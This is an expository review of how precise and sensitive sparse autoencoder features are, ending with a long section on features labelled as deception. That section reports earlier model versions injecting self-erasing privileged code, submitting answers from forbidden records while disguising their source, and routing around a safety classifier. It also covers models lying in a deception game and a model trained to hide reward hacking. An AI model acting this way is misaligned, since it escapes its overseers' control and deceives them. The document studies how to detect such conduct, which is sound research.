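Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This precision rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when the activation exceeded 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the text as a whole, so the weak activations were far from random, but three quarters of them were on other text.

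The feature also missed some Arabic. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different feature fired in exactly those places. When the model split an Arabic character into two tokens, the feature usually fired only on the second.

Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activity and the presence of Arabic script, over 40 million tokens. For an on-off feature and a rare concept, this correlation is roughly the square root of the product of precision and sensitivity, so a precision of 0.81 would imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. This estimate is rough because the real feature has graded activations, but it suggests that a good feature for an easily defined concept can miss a substantial share of the concept's instances.

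Measured precision depends on the test for whether a concept is present, so a flawed test can also give a precise feature a low score. The same researchers' test for DNA looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. Where the test and a DNA feature disagreed, the feature was nearly always right, for example when a space interrupted the sequence. For base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, the correlation between feature and test was only 0.38. The researchers attribute this mostly to their test, which also accepted other codes.

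### Strong and weak activations

People usually read a feature's 10 or 20 strongest examples before labelling it. For the Arabic feature, these would all come from the activation range in which at least 98% of the active tokens are Arabic. If the feature's sensitivity is about 0.68, it is active on about 44,000 of the 40 million tokens, so the top 20 examples are less than 0.05% of the tokens on which it is active.

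Top examples can be even more misleading for neurons. Bricken and colleagues found that many neurons seem to respond to one thing in their top examples but respond to several at lower activations. They therefore divided each feature's and neuron's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of the researchers then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant that the feature or neuron was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

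This is good evidence that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons. But sampling the intervals equally can still overstate precision, because weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones. Suppose the label is right for 25% of the tokens in the lowest interval and 98% of those in each of the other ten, and the lowest interval contains 60% of all active tokens. The three ways of choosing examples then give very different results:

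| Examples | Apparent precision |
|---|---|
| Strongest activations only | 98% |
| Equal numbers from each interval | 91% |
| Random active tokens | 54% |

Researchers can reasonably give more weight to strong activations, because these affect the model's output more. But someone who treats any activation above zero as a sign of the concept would be wrong nearly half the time. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but could also lower sensitivity.

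### Label grading in Claude 3 Sonnet

A computer can recognise Arabic script by its characters, but it can't recognise most concepts that way. For Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, judged how well a label fitted the text on which a feature was active. It used this scale:

| Grade | Relation between the label and the active text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
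| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to a distant part of the passage |
| 2 | Loosely related, or related to nearby text |
| 3 | A clean match |

The model graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features, labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations fitted the labels very well and weaker ones less well. The bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The transit feature responded weakly to text such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

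Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The autoencoder might also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. The grades don't show which of these explanations is right. To calculate precision from the grades, one must also decide which grades count as correct, since a grade of 1 requires only a vague connection.

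The researchers picked the four features because their labels were straightforward, so their scores don't show what a typical feature is like. A separate comparison is more representative because it used randomly chosen features. These scored significantly higher than neurons from the preceding layer, but that only shows that they were better than a poor alternative.

They also tested one feature on text written for the purpose. It was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. These results ruled out the labels "typo" and "typo in code" and supported "error in code". Reading more of its top examples might have suggested the same label, but would have been a less direct test of whether the feature responded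 to ordinary misspellings.

Templeton and colleagues left sensitivity largely unmeasured. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Russian and Vietnamese. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. But these sentences are about as central to the concept as text can be, so they tested only easy cases. The researchers thought a broader test would be difficult because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a concept. A feature might also represent something narrower than its label, and would then not activate on many texts chosen to fit the label.

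### Sensitivity on generated text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the second problem by not using a label. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, ten of them its strongest examples. They marked the activating tokens and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write new passages with the properties these passages share. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of ten new passages that activate it.

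This score differs from sensitivity to a label because it measures how consistently a feature responds to text like its own examples, even if its label is too broad. The feature for French insults from the earlier example could score 100%, because the new passages would also be insults in French. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

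The researchers tested 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept only features that had at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of those passages when the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 features. The results therefore exclude rare features and those that depend on a long context. These excluded features could easily include many of the ones for abstract concepts.

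Most of the remaining features scored well. Among 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or lower. Chance can't explain this many low scores, even with only ten passages per feature. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would score 0.5 or lower. So a feature can be easy to interpret and still miss most of the text that resembles its examples, although only about 6% of these features missed half or more.

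A poor score could also mean that the generated text was poor, so the researchers had people compare 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. The raters also judged 24 genuine examples and 16 passages written for other features, without knowing which was which. They found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated.

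This check is demanding because it uses only the passages that failed. It makes bad writing an unlikely explanation for most of the misses, but it can't rule out that the features respond to something people don't notice. Generated passages that put the important word too near the beginning, leaving the model little context, also failed more often. This may explain three of the eight zero scores among interpretable features.

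Tian and colleagues then compared 29 dictionaries trained on the same layer of Gemma. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. At a given size, dictionaries with more active features per token had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the features were active.

The filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. If the discarded features were less sensitive, the real decline would be steeper. The trend held with several cutoffs for the shortened passages, so this filter probably did not create it.

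The researchers also tested seven variants of sparse autoencoder on Gemma and on another small model, Pythia-160M, to see whether the trend depended on one training method. In all seven, larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. These dictionaries had only 4,000 to 65,000 features, and the decline may be slight. For Gemma, the appendix gives an average of 0.984 for the 4,000-feature dictionaries after filtering, and averages between 0.978 and 0.986 for the variants with 65,000 features. The evidence from dictionaries larger than these is more convincing.

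### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* is one possible reason for the decline. When a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one. Templeton and colleagues report that one San Francisco feature in the smallest of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the eleven never overlapped, their average sensitivity to "San Francisco" could be at most 9%, although each might detect something narrower very well.

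Tian and colleagues' test should allow for this, because the new passages imitate the narrower feature's examples. But finer distinctions are harder to imitate. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it preferred strings that decode to ordinary text. A language model asked for similar strings could easily write some that decode to gibberish. A human rater would hardly see the difference, and the feature would get a low sensitivity score because it is precise.

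The second likely reason is *absorption*, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a feature for mathematics might fire on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, which has its own feature.

The penalty on activation encourages this. Suppose the model represents mathematics by a direction p and algebra by a direction c at a right angle to it, both of length 1. Text about algebra is also about mathematics, so its activation is p + c. With one feature for each direction, both activate at strength 1 and the total penalty is 2. If the algebra feature instead points along p + c, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The mathematics feature can stay inactive on algebra if its strength is the dot product of the activation with p − c, which is 1 for other mathematics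 and 0 for algebra. Both arrangements reconstruct the activation equally well, so training favors the second, which has the lower penalty.

Training an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features also favors absorption, because absorption uses one active feature instead of two. Larger dictionaries have room for more specific features, which creates more opportunities for absorption. Raising the limit on active features weakens this tendency, which is consistent with the higher sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in denser dictionaries. They didn't test how much each cause contributes to the decline in sensitivity. One of the seven variants, the Matryoshka autoencoder, was designed to reduce problems with large dictionaries, but its sensitivity also fell.

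Absorption may also occur between concepts that only overlap, unlike in the mathematics example. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that responded to an "s" near the start of a token but missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of these, but it was also active on tokens such as "estanding", which don't begin with "s", so it wasn't a special case of the "s" feature. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest 40 or so features. The "s" feature usually had a positive value on the tokens it missed, but other features ranked higher. Some low sensitivity may therefore result from competition between features.

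Larger dictionaries cover more concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept usually had its own feature only if its frequency in the training text was at least roughly one divided by the number of features in use. By that rule, a dictionary needs about a billion features in use to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. A smaller dictionary's features may therefore be more sensitive on average, but it may have no feature for a rare concept.

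### Concepts per feature

Precision and sensitivity apply to one concept at a time. To measure how much concepts share units, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used collections of text that people had already sorted into categories. They listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each category, then divided the number of units on every list by the number on at least one list. They did this for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B and for the features of autoencoders trained on them.

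For DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, about 9% of the top-activated neurons appeared on all 14 lists. For words sorted into four parts of speech, about 38% of the top-activated neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the top-activated features in an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. The share was lower with 65,000 features. In all five collections, the autoencoders had less overlap than the neurons.

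The 9% and 38% overlaps aren't comparable, because overlap depends on the number of categories. Suppose each category's list has 80 units, of which 46 are on every list and 34 are on no other. The overlap is then 46/182, or 25%, with four categories but 46/522, or 9%, with 14, even though more than half of each list is still shared.

Choosing different categories could change the counts a lot, as it can in brain recordings. Adding an unrelated category would remove units from the set shared by all categories. Dividing the same text into narrower categories might show that a unit responds to several related things. A unit counts as shared only if it responds to all 14 DBpedia categories, so a unit that responds to 13 is excluded, as is a unit that responds to one.

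Parts of speech are a particularly difficult test for features that represent topics. A feature for football might be active on nouns, verbs and adjectives in match reports. If its mean activation were high enough, it would appear on all four lists and count as polysemantic, even though the label "football" would describe it well. If we sorted the same texts by sport, it might appear on only one list.

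Another problem with ranking units by their mean activation is that a unit with a high constant activation will be on every list, even if it is not selective for any category. This resembles the pseudosparse codes that Lehky and colleagues described in monkeys, where the same cells dominate the response to every image. Subtracting each unit's average over all the texts before making the lists would show how much of the overlap comes from such units.

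Fereidouni and colleagues also recognised that a unit might respond to several concepts at clearly different strengths. They therefore compared the full distributions of activations. If H is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and there are k concepts, their score for one unit is

√[(H of the pooled distribution − mean H of the separate distributions) / log₂ k]

The score is 0 if the unit's activations have the same distribution for every concept, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On DBpedia, the average score was 0.41 for neurons, 0.62 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.68 for the larger.

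Sparseness could explain part of this rise. The researchers gave a score of 1 to any unit activated by only one concept, so a feature that is active just once in the test set automatically scores 1. Shuffling the category labels and recalculating the scores would show how large this effect is.

Their experiments on removing concepts from the model avoid some of these problems. If each feature responded to only one concept, switching off a concept's features should damage other concepts less than switching off neurons does. Switching off features worked better than switching off neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. A gentler method, which reduced each activation according to how typical it was of the target concept, worked better with features in 38 of 40. The features thus seem to separate concepts better than neurons do, but largely through how strongly they activate. This is a weaker claim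 than that each feature responds to only one concept.

### Concepts and flat boundaries

A single feature may be unable to isolate some concepts. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds a threshold. If we picture each token as a point in space, the feature is active for all the points on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues show that a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate every example of the concept from everything else.

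Suppose a model represents the star rating of a review as a position from 1 to 5 on a line. One feature can isolate the 5-star reviews by activating above 4.5. No single feature can isolate the 4-star reviews, because they lie between the 3-star and 5-star ones. Two features can do it together if one is active above 3.5 and the other below 4.5. Each of these responds to several ratings, so it might look polysemantic on its own.

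Zhang and colleagues made an artificial dataset with one group of points in the middle of several others. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best single feature scored 0.41 at detecting the middle group, and seven features together scored 0.89.

The geometric limit is looser for real activations because they have many dimensions. Given 1,001 points in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any subset of them from the rest, unless the points happen to line up in a special way. The limit therefore matters mainly for concepts with many varied examples. The proof also concerns features that an autoencoder could have, which training might not find. It doesn't apply directly to autoencoders that keep only the strongest features, because whether a feature is kept depends on how strong the others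 are, which can give it a more complicated boundary. Across image and text data, the best detector for 12 of 15 concepts was a single feature from an autoencoder of this type.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well features match a simple concept, the first letter of a token. They used about 169,000 tokens and 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they found the least active feature that still responded to at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. Most also responded to other tokens. For example, the feature for "b" fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

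"The letter b near the start" seemed a better description, but it failed too. A rule for this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. Whether the label looked right depended on the test set, as precision does in general.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from such mismatches that polysemanticity is relative to human vocabulary, because the set of inputs that activates a feature is itself a concept, even if people have no word for it. This is a fair reason not to treat every mixed response as a defect. But if any set of inputs counts as a concept, every feature is monosemantic by definition. The useful test is whether a short description predicts the response to new inputs, as with Cammarata's explanations of neurons in InceptionV1.

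### Recurrence across training runs

A precise and sensitive feature might still be specific to one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting weights, gave it its own autoencoder, and looked for matching features. The Arabic feature's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its best match. For the typical feature, this correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is good agreement for a tiny model, although several features can share the same best match.

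Ghosh and colleagues used a stricter, one-to-one comparison. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and paired their features with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner and were both within about 45 degrees of the partner's directions.

| Training tokens | Recovered, fixed number of active features | Recovered, penalty on activation |
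|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The smaller run's reconstruction quality was close to that of the full run with 5 million tokens. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a model's activations about equally well even though most of their features differ. In one pair of features with poorly aligned directions, the smaller run's feature responded to the word "average" and surrounding mathematics, while the full run's feature responded to mathematical formatting and code.

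These figures measure agreement between runs on different amounts of data, not between runs with different starting weights. In two of the three example pairs, the features occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. If so, runs with different starting weights might agree even less. A second run on 500 million tokens with different starting weights would show how much agreement is possible.

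In earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues cite, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights learned substantially different features. A 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and others found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that do recur across runs. The runs may therefore cover the same small region of the activation space but divide it into features differently. In that case, a precision score describes one feature in one dictionary, and a claim about the model itself would need evidence from the whole group of features.

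Features also differ between dictionaries of different sizes. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, by one reader's count, only 7 of 22 features that Anthropic had listed as relevant to safety in its smallest dictionary had a related feature in the largest. If the count relied on published lists, some of the missing 15 might exist among the millions of unlisted features, and others might have split into narrower features.

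## Features labelled as deception

A feature labelled "deception" might be active when a model reads or writes about deception, or when the model itself deceives someone. Only the second kind of feature would help catch a misbehaving model. But researchers usually label features after reading ordinary text, in which deception is mostly a topic.

Templeton and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2024, when they listed features of Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed relevant to safety, including features for lying, power-seeking, flattery, security flaws in code and dangerous weapons. They warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

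The researchers also examined an untrue answer. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although it can't delete a word from the conversation. A feature that seemed to represent internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers fixed this feature at twice its maximum activation, the model said that it still knew the word. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. This is only one prompt, but a search limited to features with "deception" in their labels would have missed both of these features.

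### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to search training transcripts for misbehaviour on a large scale. It described the method in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on the abilities and risks of a new model.)

The researchers began with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrastive pairs, which are similar inputs where only one contains the concept. The researchers used these pairs to find matching features, and added others that had stood out in individual transcripts. To support the labels, the card shows each feature's strongest examples and the words it makes the model more likely to produce, but it doesn't give the labels' precision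 or sensitivity.

The researchers then took each feature's maximum activation over a transcript and flagged the transcript if this was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. This rule flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, even if none contains deception. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. Long transcripts also get more flags, because they have more tokens on which the activation could be high. If a transcript of typical length has a 1% chance of being flagged for a given feature, one ten times as long has a chance of nearly 10%. How much this matters depends on the transcripts in the calibration set, which the card doesn't describe.

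A Claude-based pipeline clustered the flagged transcripts. The researchers removed clusters in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They then reviewed the most concerning remaining clusters by hand.

This is a sensible way to find incidents, but it makes the precision of the features hard to judge. If "deception" means that the model is deceiving someone, the removed clusters are false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts those clusters contained. The published episodes had passed every stage of filtering, so they would look convincing even if 99% of the flags had been false.

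Some of the labels also fit their episodes only loosely. In one episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria of its task. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled as guilt and shame was active. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model represented its action as morally wrong, but that interpretation depends on the label being accurate.

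The two cover-ups in the card are more relevant to deception. Both came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. A feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model ran the cleanup commands.

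In the second case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted this answer without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

In this transcript, the concerning features were active during only part of the task. None were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the search was an accident. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active when the model chose the interval. But the features may only have reflected what the text said, because the model was reasoning openly that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

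A third episode is better evidence on that point. A safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model then planned to leave a gap in the script and wrote a comment telling the user to add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active while it wrote the comment, although the comment mentioned neither. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

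The researchers supported several of these readings with an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one together with a second model that turns the description back into activations. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and Anthropic warns that its own verbalizer may invent details. For the first cover-up, the verbalizer produced "cleanup to avoid detection". This agrees with the features, but both methods use activations from the same model on the same transcript. Neither method shows how often the same features are active during honest work.

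Anthropic compared staged audits with ordinary use for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits, but in only about 0.3% of roughly 2,700 turns from internal coding sessions. It also built a second detector from contrastive prompts, but the results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. The card gives no such rates for the concealment and manipulation features.

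### Silent features in a game of deception

A more direct test of a deception label is to make a model lie and check whether the labelled feature is active. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which a hidden team of fascists tries to deceive a team of liberals.

Each model received an invented record of the earlier rounds and joined in round 6 as the secret leader of the fascists. The other players demanded to know its allegiance, and it would probably lose the game if it answered honestly. A law in the game forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon anyone who broke it.

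All 38 models lied at least once, including models from the Claude, Gemini, Llama, OpenAI, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, which is too few to estimate reliably how often it lies. The game's politics don't seem to be necessary for lying, because all six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

To look at features, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Features with these four labels were inactive during most of the lies:

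- deception and betrayal
- deception and manipulation
- falsehoods in political speech
- misinformation in news contexts

The features labelled as deception were also inactive on selected examples of insider trading, in which a simulated trader uses secret information and hides it. Only feature 5665, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active during the lies.

Feature 5665 may be a good detector of lies, or it may respond to the game, in which every player has a secret role whether or not anyone lies. If the feature were active on every answer and half of the answers were lies, its sensitivity would be 100% but its precision only 50%, no better than calling every answer a lie. To tell which it responds to, one could give the model the same record but make it a liberal, so that the answer "I am a liberal" would be true.

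### Explanations for the silence

The silent features may be mislabelled, because a language model wrote the labels and could have misread the examples. Two of the four labels are also much narrower than lying in general. One would not expect a feature for misinformation in news contexts to be active when a player lies about a secret role.

Alternatively, the labels may be right but the features may have low sensitivity, possibly because of absorption. If the dictionary has a more specific feature for bluffing in games, that feature could be active in place of the general deception feature.

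The lies also differ from the text used to label the features, because in a novel or a news report, someone usually says that a character lied. The sentence "I am a liberal" contains no such clue and reads the same whether it is true or false. A feature could therefore detect descriptions of deception very well and still be inactive when the model deceives another player.

Finally, the dictionary may have no feature for the model's own lies. All five features have index numbers below 16,384, which suggests a dictionary of that size. Templeton and colleagues found that small dictionaries usually lack features for rare concepts. Descriptions of deception might be common enough in ordinary text to have a feature, but first-person lies by a language model are surely much rarer.

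These explanations predict different results on other inputs:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | The feature is also mostly inactive on new descriptions of deception |
| Low sensitivity | The feature is active on some lies of many kinds but misses many others |
| Labels from text about deception | The feature is active when a narrator says that the player lied, but not when the player lies |
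| Concept missing from the dictionary | No single feature separates lies from honest answers, but a classifier using the raw activations does |

The features' inactivity may also have been correct, since bluffing is part of the game and a model might represent it as playing a role rather than as betraying someone. If so, the insider-trading examples are a fairer test, because the deception there isn't part of a game.

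### Steering with deception features

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to prevent lies by steering, which means changing a feature's strength while the model writes. They used Llama 3.3 70B with autoencoder features from Goodfire. In the version with snails and slugs, the model still wrote "I am a Snail" when it was the secret leader of the slugs. They steered more than 100 features with deception-related labels, and none stopped the lying, even at its minimum value. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

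Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, obtained a different result with the same model and features from the same supplier. One of their features had the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", as one that DeLeeuw and colleagues had tested.

They steered deception and role-play features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The truthfulness score was 0.44 when they suppressed the features and 0.20 when they amplified them. That is about 360 truthful answers versus about 160, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But both scores come from an altered model, so to show that suppression makes the model more truthful than usual, we would also need to compare 0.44 with the unaltered model's score.

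The two results are compatible. An untrue answer on TruthfulQA usually repeats a popular mistake, whereas the player in the game contradicts a fact the model has just read. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) note in *Beyond Liars' Bench* that such benchmarks often don't separate a lack of knowledge from active deception. Berg and colleagues also steered several features at once in some experiments. If a model can use many overlapping features to produce a lie, suppressing one may have little effect.

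Berg and colleagues' main experiment concerned claims of consciousness. They told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. Suppressing any one of six example features made the model say yes almost every time, while amplifying it made this answer much rarer. They also used TruthfulQA to test whether the features affect honesty in general. The two results together are consistent with a general effect on honesty, but they would also fit features that affect how readily the model gives a stock answer, such as a popular misconception or a standard denial of consciousness.

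### Causal effects and selectivity

Steering can't establish when a feature is active, because that depends on the encoder. When researchers steer with a feature, they add its decoder direction whether or not the encoder would have activated the feature.

Suppose a feature that makes a model sound confident is active in 1,000 lies and 99,000 honest answers. Suppressing it might prevent all 1,000 lies, because the model can't lie convincingly without sounding confident. The feature would have a large causal effect on lying but a precision of 1% as a detector of lies. Conversely, suppressing a feature that is active in every lie and nowhere else might have no effect, if later layers rely on other features. The failed steering in the game is therefore not evidence of poor selectivity either.

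Anthropic steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview with directions for emotions. Adding the direction for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. This shows that the directions had a causal effect on destructive actions, but it does not show that they detect them.

Adding and subtracting a feature can also have the same effect. In one transcript, the model searched for credentials it didn't have permission to use. Subtracting a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour, because the model no longer considered the idea and worked by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced it, because the model noticed the danger and refused. A researcher who tested only one of these would have misunderstood the feature's role.

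### Lie detection with raw activations

Researchers can try to detect lies without a feature labelled as deception by training a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is a lie. Its inputs can be the raw activations or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Features are supposed to separate concepts that overlap in the raw activations, so they might be expected to work better.

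Moustafa and colleagues found that the two kinds of input performed similarly on Gemma 2 27B. This counts against the idea that autoencoders isolate deception more cleanly, but it also suggests that they preserve most of the relevant information. The comparison doesn't measure how good any individual feature is, because a probe can combine thousands of them.

How well probes detected lies depended heavily on the type of lie. In a separate test on the raw activations of another model, Mistral Small 3.1, Moustafa and colleagues tried probes on four kinds of lie from an existing benchmark. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random lie higher than a random truthful answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The middle column shows results for a simple linear probe trained on other data. For the last column, they asked the model whether its previous answer was deceptive, then trained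 a probe on its activations for half of each test set and tested it on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

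A score of 0.13 means the probe usually ranked truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. The last column shows that the activations contain information about each kind of lie, but the probe trained on other data didn't use it correctly. It is therefore less likely that a single "deception" feature works for every kind of lie, though the two columns also differ in which tokens the probes read.

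Features can also separate two groups of responses while having little to do with honesty. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran 149 insider-trading prompts on a Llama model and ranked features by the difference in mean activation between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. Visualisations of the features showed a clear separation between the two groups. The features with the largest differences included ones for quantity fields in structured data, trade-execution code and securities regulation. A response that makes a trade is likely to contain a quantity and a trade command, so such features might separate the groups equally well if the trades were legal.

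### Choosing and measuring on the same data

Researchers who rank thousands of features by how well they separate two groups will overestimate the top features' selectivity if they measure it on the same examples. Suppose someone tests 65,536 features on 20 lies and 20 honest answers, and none of the features is related to lying. If the activations are independent and normally distributed, the best feature's average activation will still be about 1.4 standard deviations higher on the lies than on the honest answers. A threshold halfway between the two averages would be right about 75% of the time on these 40 answers, but only half the time on new ones.

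This is called *circular selection*. It exaggerates real effects too, because a feature is more likely to be chosen if chance has increased its score. The remedy is to choose the features on one part of the data and measure them on another.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, illustrate how the problem can arise with steering. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's output from its input. Their prompts gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word, so a model that followed the instruction by openly declining to answer would also count as deceptive.

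The researchers kept a feature if steering with it changed a deceptive answer into a non-deceptive one or the reverse, which gave them 112 features. They then steered the ten most common features together on their set of 100 prompts and again counted the changed answers. Suppressing the features made every deceptive answer non-deceptive. This shows strong control over the output, but the researchers had selected the features for this effect, apparently on the same prompts.

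The control groups contained other features from the same collection, so the experiment tested whether the common features worked better than the rest, not whether the collection would work on new prompts. Amplifying the ten features made 50% of the deceptive answers non-deceptive, the opposite of the intended effect. Strong steering may partly just disrupt the model's answers.

### Concealment and confession

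An independent researcher searched for deception features on a much larger scale. The search used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and to hide this objective. The researcher took 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the objective and one that confesses it, and ran both answers through the model. The researcher then averaged the activations over each answer and converted each average into values for 65,536 autoencoder features.

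With so many features, testing each at the usual 5% level could produce about 3,300 false positives. To limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%, the researcher used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and gives a threshold of about 0.00000076. Forty-three features passed and were more active in answers that concealed something, although one of the five in the published list has a p-value of 0.0000045, too high to pass.

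The researcher chose and measured the features on the same pairs, which can inflate the results. But it can't have inflated them much, because with 3,573 answers in each group, the best of 65,536 unrelated features would differ between the groups by only about 0.1 standard deviations. The pattern also recurred in a separate release of the data.

The effects are small. The lowest p-value among the listed features is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations under the test in the published code. If the activations were normally distributed, the best threshold would classify only about 55% of the answers correctly. A very low p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to detect concealment.

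The researcher ran three controls. In the first, across 57,000 examples, the features responded no differently to exploiting the reward system than to not exploiting it. They therefore don't respond to every kind of bad behaviour the model learned.

The second control included the prompt and earlier conversation in the average, and the effect disappeared. The researcher concluded that the signal is specific to the answer, but the effect would disappear for almost any feature. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so including it in the average shrinks the difference between them. The description mentions a paired test, but the published code uses a test for independent samples. A paired test would largely remove the variation between prompts, which an independent test treats as noise.

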